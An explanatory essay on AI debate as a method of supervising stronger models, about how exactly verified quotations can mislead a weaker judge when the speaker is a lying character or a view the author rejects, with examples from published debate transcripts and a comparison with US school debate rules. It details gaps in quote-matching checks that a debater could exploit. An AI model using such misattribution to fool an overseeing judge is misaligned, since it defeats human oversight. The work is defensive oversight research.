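# Labelling who is speaking in the passages that AI debaters quote

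## Why an exact quotation can still mislead

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people or programs checking their work. Two debaters, usually language models, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They reasoned that a judge who could not find the answer alone might still recognise it if each debater had a motive to expose the other's mistakes.

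Researchers who want to test this need debaters who know something the judge does not, which is easy to arrange by keeping a text from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The debaters had the whole story, while the judge had only the question, two possible answers and a transcript of three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater in each round. The transcript was therefore at most 900 words, perhaps a sixth of the story's length, and this included the debaters' own arguments as well as their quotations.

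With debate, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the answers. When a single model argued for one answer with no opponent, model judges were right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, well above the 76% that model judges reached with debate.

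Some debates don't involve a story hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, includes a debate over a competitive programming problem, where who is speaking in a source text is hardly an issue. But when the judge has not read the text, quotations are the judge's only direct view of it. Debaters can invent quotations, so experimenters have a program compare each one with the original. The judge's instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) explain that a verified quotation is a direct string match with the article, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also marks genuine quotations for the judge. This check catches invented quotations, but a debater can still mislead the judge by accurately quoting someone who is lying.

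### Four labels and a dry river bed

Take an invented passage:

> Harlan looked at the dry bed. "There is water under us, plenty of it," he told the crew, and hoped they would not ask to see it. They would drink tomorrow, of course they would.

Suppose the question is whether there is water under the river bed. The debater arguing for "yes" quotes "There is water under us, plenty of it." The program finds those exact words in the text and correctly marks the quotation as verified. But Harlan is the speaker, and in the rest of the sentence, which the judge does not see, he is hoping that nobody will ask for proof. Anyone reading the full passage will suspect a bluff. A judge who sees only the quotation could easily mistake it for the narrator's statement that the water is there.

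The narration does not quite prove Harlan wrong, since he could strike water by luck in the next chapter, but it makes his word less valuable as evidence. The quotation misleads because of what the debater uses it to support. If the question had been what Harlan told his crew, the same eight words would be the best evidence in the book.

A voice label is a debater's statement of who is speaking in a quoted passage. Harlan's line is *character speech*, the words or thoughts of a character in a story. "Harlan looked at the dry bed" is a *narrator report*, something the story's narrator states. Non-fiction needs two more labels, and this made-up sentence contains an example of each: "Critics of the dam say the valley has no groundwater, but three surveys have found it." The critics' claim is a *cited opposing view*, a position the author presents to reject or discuss. The claim about the surveys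 is an *authorial assertion*, which the author makes in their own name. A debater who quotes only "the valley has no groundwater" makes the author appear to hold the opposite view, even though the quotation is exact.

The last sentence of the Harlan passage, "They would drink tomorrow, of course they would", is harder to label because it has no quotation marks and no "he thought". It could be the narrator telling the reader in advance that the crew will get their water. It could equally be Harlan steadying himself with the thought "They will drink tomorrow, of course they will", with the verbs moved into the past to match the narration. It could also be the thought of the crew, who have just heard good news, with their "we" turned into "they". Literary scholars use the term "free indirect discourse" for narration that gives a character's thoughts without quotation marks or a tag such as "she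 thought". The "of course" sounds like a man talking himself into something, which favours Harlan, but nothing in the three sentences settles whose words these are. The sentence establishes that the crew will drink only if it is the narrator's, because a character's thought would show only that someone wants to believe it.

### How the voice bears on the truth

The philosopher Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a news report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. A reporter who asserts something commits herself to its truth, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must believe it. If she falls short, readers can call her mistaken, careless or dishonest. Murdoch writes sentences of the same form, with words in their ordinary meanings, but takes on none of these commitments. She has made no mistake if no lieutenant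 named Andrew Chase-White ever pottered about a Dublin garden in 1916. Searle says she is pretending to assert. The pretence is no more deceitful than a game of charades, because author and reader share a convention that suspends the usual commitments.

Unlike Murdoch, Harlan asserts, inside the story, that there is water, and his crew are entitled to hold him to it. His assertion looks defective by Searle's rules because he seems to have no evidence and may not believe what he says. The author who invented him has asserted nothing about water.

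Searle also argued that no feature of grammar or meaning identifies a text as fiction, because the author's intention is what makes it fiction. If he is right, a judge cannot tell from a quotation's wording whether it comes from fiction, let alone who is speaking. Bell and Ryan (2019), in *Introduction*, their survey of the theory of fictional worlds, hold instead that readers can usually pick out fiction in a blind test, but they have whole narratives in mind. Eight words give a judge far less to go on, and the best reason for adding a label is that it provides information the quotation does not contain.

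Sometimes the surrounding text shows whose words or thoughts are being quoted. Murdoch's novel begins "Ten more glorious days without horses!", and only the next sentence names the lieutenant who is thinking it. A reader who sees the exclamation alone can't tell whose thought it is, but can find out by reading one more line. Rereading the Harlan passage, however, doesn't show whom to attribute its last sentence to.

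Searle explained how an answer about a novel can be true even if novelists only pretend to assert. He separated statements in a story from statements about it. The statement that Dr Watson married and Sherlock Holmes did not is true about Conan Doyle's stories, as anyone can check by reading them, though it is false about real people, since neither man existed. The answers that debaters defend in the short-story experiments are statements about stories, so the judge needs to know which sentences in a story establish what happened in it.

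Theorists of narrative give most of that authority to the narrator. *Possible Worlds*, an entry in an online handbook of narratology (the study of how stories work), describes a model by Marie-Laure Ryan in which the physical facts that the narrator asserts make up the actual world of the text. Each character has a private picture of that world, which may be wrong. Lubomír Doležel argued that a third-person narrator's statements establish the facts of a story while a character's do not. He called this power authentication, and Bell and Ryan credit him with the concept. Szabó, a literary scholar, observes that readers automatically take a third-person narrator's words as true. So readers accept that the bed under Harlan's feet is dry because the narrator says so, but they have only Harlan's word that there is water beneath it.

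A narrator's authority has limits. According to *Narrator*, an entry in the same handbook, a third-person narrator's knowledge can be beyond challenge, but a narrator who is a person in the story can know only what a person could know. Searle describes Conan Doyle as pretending to be Watson making assertions, and Watson can be wrong. Only personal narrators like Watson can be unreliable. The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term in 1961. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition: a narrator is reliable "when he speaks for or acts in accordance with the norms of the work" and unreliable otherwise. Booth meant the norms of the implied author, the figure whose values a reader infers from the book as a whole. Brei and colleagues find this vague, with some justification. Later critics have relied more on clues in the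 text that give readers reason to doubt the narrator, but those clues are difficult to spot.

Booth's unreliable narrator is mistaken, or claims qualities that the author denies him. Booth did not count deliberate lying as unreliability. The difference matters less to a debate judge than to a critic, because an exact quotation from either sort of narrator can be false. Suppose Harlan told the story himself and wrote, "I looked at the dry bed. There was water under us, plenty of it." The correct label for the second sentence would be narrator report, but the sentence would be exactly as reliable as his speech to the crew. A debater could use the label honestly and still make Harlan seem more reliable than he is.

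Fiction can also contain assertions by the author. Searle took the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine claim by Tolstoy that belongs to the novel but not to its story. The answer to a question about the plot will rarely depend on a sentence like that, but the answer to a question about what Tolstoy thought might.

With non-fiction the commitments are real, and the label has to show whose they are. Searle's own paper, for example, states a view that he rejects: "The writer or speaker of fiction has his own repertoire of illocutionary acts". An illocutionary act is something a person does in speaking, such as stating, asking or promising, so the sentence seems to make storytelling one more act of this kind. Three sentences earlier, Searle says he is about to consider a wrong answer, and in the sentence after the quoted one he calls the analysis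 incorrect. The quotation would pass any check of its wording, and a judge who had not read the paper would have no reason to doubt that the view was Searle's.

### Three separate questions

Checking a quotation means asking separately whether the words are in the text, whose words they are, and whether they are true. A matching program answers the first question. A voice label names a speaker, but somebody still has to check it, because the debater who supplies it wants to win. Neither shows that the words are true. Searle's reporter can be wrong while speaking entirely in her own name, and the critics of the dam could be right about the valley whether or not the passage's author agrees with them.

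A judge should therefore use the label to decide what to ask about a passage, not to rank its credibility with narrators at the top and characters at the bottom. In a detective story, the solution often comes from the detective, who is a character, so a judge who discounted all character speech would throw out the answer. For character speech, the judge should ask whether the character knows the facts and has a reason to hide them, and for a cited opposing view, what the author says in reply.

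Debate can largely handle the Harlan case already, because the opponent has the text too. The opponent can quote "hoped they would not ask to see it", the program will verify those words as well, and the bluff is then fairly plain. But the reply uses up part of a 150-word allowance, and the opponent has to notice the trick and choose to use words on it. If the opponent merely states that Harlan is lying, the judge has one debater's word against the other's. With the sentence about drinking tomorrow, no further quotation from the passage would help either side.

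It is unknown how often judges go wrong in this way. The accuracy figures from Khan and colleagues do not measure how many wrong verdicts began with a mistake about who was speaking. A small search of research preprints found no published test of checked voice labels in AI debate, though one may exist.

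## What quote checking certifies in debates over short stories

The stories that Khan and colleagues hid from their judges come from QuALITY, a collection of long English texts with multiple-choice questions. Pang, Parrish and colleagues report in *QuALITY* (2021) that the texts average about 5,000 tokens and that the people who wrote and checked the questions had read each text in full. Other readers, who had only 45 seconds to look at the text, could not answer about half the questions, so skimming is not enough. The language models that Pang and colleagues tried scored 55.4%, compared with 93.5% for people.

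QuALITY includes both fiction and journalism, such as articles from *Slate*, but Khan and colleagues' main experiments used only its science-fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s. A judge cannot guess the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge. However, using only fiction means the results are relevant to labelling the voices of narrators and characters, but hardly to labelling those of writers and the opponents they quote.

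To get hard questions with clear answers, Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time got it right and fewer than half of the hurried readers did. The unhurried readers also had to agree that it was answerable and unambiguous, and Khan and colleagues dropped questions that needed very little context. Each question had four options, and the debaters argued over the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had picked as the best decoy. A good decoy has support in the text, and Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research partly because many quotations can make the decoy look true.

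The questions may be less demanding than this suggests. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reused 202 of the questions on 20 of the stories and reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. Its example is "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?", and the answer is that he expected a reward. A debater can fit a decisive paragraph into a speech. But when the question is about a motive, debaters may also quote what the character says about himself, and characters are not always candid about money.

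### How a quotation becomes verified

Khan and colleagues told each debater to put tags around any words taken from the story. A program then removed punctuation from the tagged words and the story, converted both to lower case, and searched the story for the quotation. It marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match, and as unverified otherwise. The program left words in ordinary quotation marks without tags unchanged, and the judge was told not to trust them. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

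This rule sensibly allows for a miscopied comma, but it also ignores quotation marks. Harlan's "There is water under us, plenty of it" is dialogue, but a debater who drops the quotation marks and tags the words still gets a verified quotation, and the judge has no sign that anybody is speaking. A debater can also present a question as a statement, since "You found water?" and "You found water" are identical without punctuation. A quotation can begin anywhere, so a debater could lift "the well was dry" from "Nobody on the crew believed the well was dry". These gaps are inferences from the matching rule, and Khan and colleagues do not report seeing debaters exploit them.

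Judges can give the verified mark a lot of weight. At first, the model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Khan and colleagues then rewrote its instructions and tested it on transcripts from 150 questions, changing only the marks on the quotations. The judge's accuracy was high when they marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified, and low when they marked the right side's that way. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding.

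Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which models used arguments alone, quotations alone, or both. The model judge did best with quotations alone. It did worst with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Exact quotations therefore help a judge on the whole, even if some of them mislead. The debaters' own sentences mislead the judge more, and they include the words a debater puts before a quotation, such as "Paul says", which the program doesn't check when it checks the quotation.

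### What judges achieved

The first experiments on these questions found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed people one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and found that the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

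Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suspected that the judges in those experiments had too little need of the debaters. Those judges could look at the text for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, so Michael and colleagues gave their own judges no access to it. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. A side panel listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge follow the plot but did not identify the speakers.

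Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the judge questions a single expert who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used evidence poorly. It supplied less than half as much new quotation per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used.

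In an autumn 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on debaters trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Each debater had a single turn, and no people acted as judges.

Khan and colleagues improved their debaters without training them. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. The second model had not read the story, so it could judge how convincing a quotation looked but could not independently check who was speaking. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even though this selection could have favoured misleading quotations. The final human trial collected 953 judgements from 21 judges on 47 questions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished transcript.

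*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the methods on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat the judge's unaided answers on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, as with QuALITY, but results against the unaided judge were mixed on the other tasks.

These figures are out of date, because models have improved greatly since 2024. The matching rule, however, has the same limits whichever model is debating. It shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, and a much better debater may choose those words more cleverly.

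### Nobody counted the wrong voices

Both research teams studied the cases in which judges chose the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 such cases from their final human trial, reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. Judges had gone wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. In 26% that debater had not responded adequately to the opponent, and in another overlapping 26% the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%. (A single failure could have several causes.)

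Michael and colleagues used similar categories. In 46% of their failed debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. Neither team had a category for cases where the judge mistook who was speaking in a quotation, or where the quoted character was lying. Such cases could have been counted as poor quotation, inattention or inadequate reply.

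Human judges got 12% of the debates wrong in Khan and colleagues' final trial and 16% in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so mistakes about voice can't have caused more errors than that. The true figures must be much lower, since some failures had nothing to do with voice. In 13% of Michael and colleagues' failed debates, for example, the question was faulty. Both teams released their debates, so someone could count how many failures involved mistakes about voice.

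### Two strangers in Tangier

In one of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues printed, the answer depends entirely on who is speaking. The question is what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. The right answer is that he is looking for a source of protein, and the decoy is that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

Near the end of the story, Paul and the narrator tell each other why they have come to Earth. The narrator asks first. Paul says he is "researching for one of our meat trusts", explains that humanoid flesh is a delicacy, and asks "How about you?" The narrator replies that he is "scouting the place for thrill tourists" and describes how he stirs up wars for them to watch. Paul frowns and says that this could spoil a lot of good meat. Only the narrator's opening question and Paul's last remark have any indication of who is speaking, so the reader works out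 who says the two lines in between from the order of the conversation.

Debater A, who had the right answer, quoted the line about meat trusts. Debater B quoted the line about tourists and said that Paul had spoken it. Both quotations were exact. In the second round, Debater A objected that the tourist line was the narrator's, but supported this only by quoting the line about meat trusts again. Debater B repeated the tourist line and called the meat research an additional detail. In the third round, Debater A repeated its objection and the quotation. Debater B insisted that Paul was the speaker, and said he gave the tourist line in reply when the narrator asked what he was doing on Earth. The narrator does ask Paul that question in the story, but the tourist line isn't Paul's.

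The judge chose the tourists, with 55% confidence. It fairly complained that neither side had produced verified evidence such as "said Paul", then gave the highlighting of Debater B's quotation as a reason for its choice: "I trust their word in that quote really being Paul." The judge took the highlighting as support for Debater B's claim about the speaker, but it showed only that the words were in the story, and Debater A's quotation was just as exact.

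Khan and colleagues attribute this failure to Debater A's poor choice of quotations, and add that the word limit ruled out quoting the whole exchange. The exchange would have fit, since it is about 90 words long and the cap was 150. Debaters were told to aim for about 100 words, so quoting all of it would have left little room for argument, but a small part would have been enough. Paul's frown and his remark about spoiling good meat take up 14 words, which include his name and show him reacting to somebody else's line of work.

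A voice label would have helped only if it named the speaker. Both disputed lines are character speech, so two debaters could have honestly labelled them that way and still disagreed about Paul. The narrator is also a character, and he speaks the tourist line aloud in conversation, so a debater who correctly attributed it to him could still mislabel it as a narrator report.

### Will the opponent object?

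The usual reply to worries about misleading quotations is that the opponent can expose them, as Harlan's opponent could. Khan and colleagues encouraged this by promising debaters credit for showing that an opponent's quotation was misleading, and by telling them to use the second round to attack the opponent's argument. In the Tangier debate, the opponent objected promptly and then objected again, but the judge still got the answer wrong.

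Such an objection worked in another of their printed debates, about a boy called Eddie and his friend Teena. The debater with the wrong answer claimed that Eddie taught Teena about isotopes on a hike, and quoted his explanation at length. Eddie did say those words, but at dinner, after the hike. The opponent pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The judge accepted that the lesson took place at dinner and chose the right answer with 85% confidence. This opponent supported the objection with a new quotation, whereas Debater A in the Tangier debate repeated one that the judge had already seen.

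A debater who names the speaker correctly may still mislead the judge. Michael and colleagues print a debate about a story called "The Cool War", in which the question is why a Russian agent named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the decoy is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the decoy quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation was exact, and the debater named Pashkov as the speaker. But Pashkov is a spy, and he pockets the Cubans' invoice during the same meeting, so he may be lying to them about his motive.

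The opponent answered with quotations about what Pashkov did later. One, from the narration, describes him dropping the invoice in a stolen car. In another, someone reports that the arrested Cubans "say they've been framed by a fat little Russian". This is weak evidence by itself, since it is a secondhand account of what two suspects claim, but the claim is true and the narration about the invoice supports it. The judge asked whether the Russian was Pashkov. The debater quoted a line in which Pashkov gives his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat", and included the words "Pashkov said". The judge put the chance of the right answer at 30% after the first arguments and at 99% by the end.

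Michael and colleagues also ran the question as a consultancy. A human expert argued for the decoy, using the same line about disturbances near the United States, and this time the judge did not reach the right answer. One pair of sessions proves little, but in the wider results, human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues' failed consultancy shows that a consultant can use honest witnesses to support a wrong answer. The question is why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant argued that he is using a false name. The consultant quoted a post office worker who had not heard of Gorka and reported that the police had not either. These witnesses were telling the truth and the consultant identified them correctly, but they had no way of knowing whether a man they had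 never heard of was an alien. The judge leaned towards the false name, again with 55% confidence. An opponent could have quoted a remark about centuries spent visiting star systems, which would probably have settled the argument, even though it is also character speech.

The researchers picked all of these transcripts to illustrate a point, so we can't tell from them how often opponents object or how often an objection succeeds. The error analyses suggest that some opponents don't object when they should. Inadequate replies to the other side contributed to 26% of the failed debates in Khan and colleagues' study and 21% in Michael and colleagues'. Michael and colleagues' judges gave GPT-4 a score of 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Later models may well do better.

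Even a debater who always objects to misattributed quotations needs evidence to show the judge. Evidence is easy to find when the story names the speaker beside the words, but harder to find in a run of dialogue where readers track the speakers by counting turns. Some of Michael and colleagues' judges partly solved this by asking for the text on either side of a quotation. When the transcript is fixed, the judge cannot ask, so the opponent has to think of supplying that text.

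Judges would still need this evidence even if lying carried a severe penalty. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule, partly because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and partly because a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. A judge applying the rule in Tangier would have known that one debater was wrong about Paul, but not which one to vote against.

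## The American school debate rule on quoting views an author rejects

High-school debaters in the United States also quote sources that their judges have not read, sometimes from passages where an author describes a view in order to reject it. The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), the country's largest body for school speech and debate, has a rule about such passages. The rule resembles voice labelling, but it has only one label and penalises debaters who leave it out.

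The NSDA's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) defines a "straw argument" as a position that an author introduces "for the purpose of refuting, discrediting or characterizing it". A debater may quote a straw argument but must acknowledge that it is one when first reading it aloud. If the debater doesn't acknowledge this and the opponent questions the quotation, the debater has broken the rule.

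In the invented sentence about the dam, "Critics of the dam say the valley has no groundwater, but three surveys have found it," the author rejects the critics' claim. A debater may read out "the valley has no groundwater" after explaining that the author disagrees, perhaps to show that the dam has critics or to argue that they are right. A debater who gives only the author's name and those five words is relying on a straw argument.

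The NSDA's term "straw argument" is a little misleading, because it covers strong arguments that the author has stated fairly as well as the feeble caricatures usually called straw men. The word "characterizing" widens the term further. A historian who explains what medieval doctors believed about fever has introduced a straw argument in this sense, even if she never refutes them. The term therefore matches the label "cited opposing view" quite closely, since that label also covers positions an author merely discusses.

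### One label and a default

Debaters must say the author's last name and the year of publication when they introduce a quotation. If they add nothing, the judge takes the words as that author's own view, so debaters only have to say when they are not. This saves time, because most of the non-fiction sentences that debaters quote are presumably the author's own claims. In Public Forum, one of the four kinds of debate that the rule covers, each team has only 13 minutes of speeches.

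Under this default, a debater who doesn't say whose view a quotation expresses has to be treated as attributing it to the author. The manual is not quite clear about that. Its definition covers a debater who "asserts incorrectly" that the author holds the view, while a note below the definition covers one who merely fails to acknowledge the straw argument and is then questioned. The NSDA's *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules*, a guide for judges, more clearly defines the violation as failing to indicate aloud that the evidence is a straw argument or is not the author's conclusion. On that reading, a debater who gives only a name, a year and a quotation has implicitly labelled the quotation as the author's own assertion.

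The manual's note also requires debaters to make the acknowledgement at the first reading, so apparently they cannot wait to be caught and then admit that the view was somebody else's. But under the note, leaving out the acknowledgement is a violation only after the opponent has questioned it. If only the judge notices the omission, the judge may have to ignore it.

The label does not identify who holds the view. A debater could honestly call the groundwater claim a straw argument and leave the judge to guess whether it came from engineers, farmers or a rival politician. A "character speech" label would have had the same weakness in the Tangier debate.

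In 2016 the NSDA adopted a casebook of questions and answers about the evidence rules. It defines a straw argument more narrowly than the rule does, as a hypothetical statement that the same author later disproves. The critics' claim about groundwater isn't hypothetical, and a judge would have to decide whether three surveys had disproved it. The rule's definition is better because it depends on the author's purpose, which a reader can usually find out without settling the argument.

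In another casebook question, a debater accepts a philosopher's arguments but thinks they support a different conclusion. This is allowed if the debater makes clear that the analysis is their own. Otherwise, a judge might credit the philosopher with the debater's conclusion. A straw argument label would be wrong in this case because the quoted words express the philosopher's view.

The rule fits fiction poorly. The casebook allows debaters to use narratives as evidence, but a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue is not normally introducing a position in order to refute it. Harlan's promise of water would probably fall outside the definition, and the default would then wrongly attribute his words to the novelist.

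### How the rule developed

The NSDA was called the National Forensic League (NFL) until 2014, and the NFL's *HS Competition Events Guide* (2012) had no straw argument rule. The guide prohibited "serious distortion", which meant adding or deleting words so as to change the author's position, and evidence that was not in the source cited. An opponent might have argued that leaving out "Critics of the dam say" was a deletion, but a quotation that began after those words had nothing removed from inside it and matched the source exactly. Quote checking leaves the same gap in AI debate, because such a quotation would pass the check.

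The league proposed new rules in autumn 2013. Everyday Debate's blog post *Debate Evidence Rules Changes for 2014-15* (2013) paraphrased them and listed several kinds of "misrepresented evidence", including presenting a "straw-man" argument as the source's conclusion, claiming a different conclusion from the source's, and exaggerating the impacts it described. By the second year of the trial, according to the NSDA's *District Tournament Operations Manual* (2014), the rules defined the straw argument separately and no longer included the broader categories. If the blog's paraphrase is accurate, the drafters stopped trying to punish every misleading use of a source and kept a rule that a judge can often apply by reading the page.

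The NSDA's rules for 2015–16, printed in the summer 2015 issue of its magazine, *Rostrum*, contain the same definition. The definition has hardly changed since, except that "his or her own position" is now "their own position". The NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) had reached version 2026.1.5 by March 2026. *District-Specific Reminders*, a guide for judges at a tournament that season, reprints the current straw argument rule.

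None of the NSDA's definitions since 2014 mentions intent. Wisconsin's debate coaches' association (WDCA) added it to its own rules, which apply only at the state tournament. WDCA's *Guide to the New Evidence Standards for Judges* dates the change to the association's autumn 2016 meeting and defines a straw argument as "intentionally" reading a position that the author presents in order to refute it. Under the *Guide to the New Evidence Standards for Debaters*, a debater who inadvertently reads such a position loses the argument but not the round.

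The Wisconsin rule is more lenient on honest mistakes, which are easy to make when a debater has bought a ready-made quotation and never seen the rest of the article. It is also harder to apply, because the judge can tell from the source that the author rejects the view, but not whether the debater knew. A debater who cheated has a reason to plead carelessness, since the penalty for it is much lighter.

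### Three pages around a quotation

A debater who suspects a straw argument needs to see the source. The NSDA requires debaters to show an opponent the relevant pages during the round if asked, and judges can see them after the round. For a book, debaters need to supply only the quoted page and the pages directly before and after it, so an opponent may have only those three pages to check.

At 300 words a page, the window would contain about 900 words, which is as long as the longest transcript Khan and colleagues' debate format allowed. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than three and a half minutes to read it. In Lincoln-Douglas, the NSDA's one-against-one format, each debater has four minutes of preparation time for the whole round, so checking one quotation thoroughly could use nearly all of it. In practice, an opponent would skim for phrases such as "critics say" or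 "this is mistaken".

Three pages would be more than enough to show that Searle rejects the view, since he makes his disagreement clear within a few sentences of it. But some writers spend a whole chapter on the other side's case. If the chapter opens with "Defenders of the dam reason as follows" and the refutation starts twenty pages later, a quotation from the middle will look like the author's own opinion to anyone who reads only those three pages.

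The casebook also accepts a page from a published handbook or a file from a debate institute as sufficient proof of a quotation's source, though the debater remains responsible for the evidence. Both supply ready-cut quotations, which may come with less context than the original. If the handbook's compiler cut a quotation just before the author's rebuttal, a debater could comply with a request for the source without showing the opponent that the author disagrees.

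A separate ban on ellipses stops debaters from cutting words out of the middle of a quotation. They may skip words when reading aloud, but the skipped words must stay in the text they hand over, so an opponent can still see a "critics say" that wasn't read out. If the quotation starts after those words, the opponent has to ask for the source page to see them.

### What an objection can cost

The four main violations in the NSDA manual differ in how an opponent can raise them and in what happens to a debater found to have committed them.

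| Violation | What the debater did | Can a formal allegation stop the round? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Added or deleted words, significantly altering the author's conclusion, or left added words unbracketed | Yes | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
| Non-existent evidence | Could not or would not produce the source, or cited words it does not contain | Yes | Loss and disqualification, though producing the source in time can avert the disqualification |
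| Clipping | Claimed to have read text aloud but skipped some of it | Yes | Loss and no speaker points |
| Straw argument | Presented a view as the author's own when the author had introduced it to refute, discredit or characterise it | No | Loss and no speaker points |

When a debater formally alleges a violation, such as distortion, the judge ends the round, examines the evidence and gives the loss to the debater who broke the rule, or to the accuser if there was no violation. After the round, a coach can also take an allegation of distortion or non-existent evidence to the committee running the tournament, and the accuser takes the loss if the allegation fails.

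Neither procedure covers straw arguments. The opponent has to raise the matter in a speech or during cross-examination, and the judge weighs it like any other point while the debate continues. An accuser who is wrong wastes some speaking time and may annoy the judge, but does not automatically lose. The accused debater loses if the judge accepts the accusation, so the opponent can gain a great deal from a weak objection at little risk.

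The accused debater also needs time to answer. If an opponent raises the issue in the last speech of the round, the debater cannot reply, although a judge can still ask to see the pages. If the judge ignores or misapplies the rule, a coach can appeal, but only if somebody raised the issue during the round.

The NSDA's own documents conflict on straw arguments. *CX, LD, PF*, a checklist for students, lists them among the violations a debater can formally protest during a round, and warns that whoever makes a formal protest will win or lose by the judge's decision. The manual allows formal protests "only" for distortion, non-existent evidence and clipping, and tells readers to interpret its event rules literally. The guide for judges lists the same three violations. A student who follows the checklist could therefore stop a round over a straw argument and lose it under a procedure that the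 manual doesn't allow for that complaint.

Wisconsin allows formal allegations of straw arguments. As with the other violations, an accuser whose allegation proves invalid loses the round. If the judge decides the straw argument was inadvertent, the debate resumes without it, so the judge can deal with a bad quotation without deciding the round on it.

### What coaches and debaters complain about

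There seems to be no published count of straw argument rulings, so nobody can say how often opponents object or how often they are right. The available complaints are about misrepresented evidence in general. In the comments on Everyday Debate's post, one reader said they had never been asked for evidence in a Public Forum round. The blogger replied that requests were frequent in their state, and that judges usually ignored misrepresented evidence rather than disqualifying anyone. That is one person's impression from 2013, but judges may well be reluctant to disqualify a teenager over a quotation.

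*The Growing Need for Evidence Ethics in Debate* argues that debaters rarely have explicit proof that an opponent has cut a quotation misleadingly, and that what counts as misrepresentation is vague. It recommends that debaters share their evidence. The straw argument rule reduces some of the vagueness by considering the author's purpose, and the three-page window supplies some of the proof. Neither helps much when an author half agrees with the view or reports it without comment.

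The NSDA manual acknowledges that one judge may find a violation where the others find none. When several judges hear a round, they must decide on an alleged violation without conferring, and the majority prevails. The manual also requires anyone who accuses a debater of altering a quotation to have the source. In the casebook's example, a debater who claims that an opponent deleted the word "not", but has no copy of the source, has not made a legitimate challenge.

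### What would change in AI debate

AI debaters would have less trouble obtaining the source, because both have the full text from the start. The program that verifies a quotation has already found its place in the text, so it could quickly show the surrounding passage. But somebody would still have to read that passage, and a window of 900 words would be a large part of a short story.

Opponents in a school debate can often choose a few suspicious quotations to check, but this depends on the kind of debate. The blogger ethanelasky, in *“Debate” is not an activity*, says the NSDA's national tournament caters to debate for ordinary listeners. On the separate national circuit, debaters speak at two or three times normal speed, use a great deal of evidence and argue before experienced judges. An AI debate with a 900-word transcript contains few quotations, but researchers may run thousands of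 such debates. People could not read three pages for every quotation, so a model would have to do most of the checking.

School debate judges are also people, who can read a page and decide what its author meant. A weaker model acting as judge might need special instructions to detect a missing voice label, just as Khan and colleagues' model judge needed instructions to take the marks on quotations into account.

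Penalties would also work differently for AI debaters. A student found to have broken the evidence rules may be reported to their school, lose all merit points from the district or national tournament, or be expelled from the association. These penalties can't be applied to a model. Its developers can penalise mislabelling if they use debate results to train it, but a model that they are not training will not change its behaviour because it lost the last debate.

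Designers of AI debates should be most reluctant to copy the rule's automatic loss. A tournament can reasonably give victory to the student who followed the rules, whichever side that student was assigned. But the judge in an AI debate is trying to find the right answer, and an automatic loss could lead to a wrong verdict because an honest debater misread one passage. Wisconsin's penalty for inadvertent straw arguments would be safer, since it removes the argument and lets the judge decide on the rest of the evidence.

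## How lawyers must mark dissents, asides and quotations within quotations

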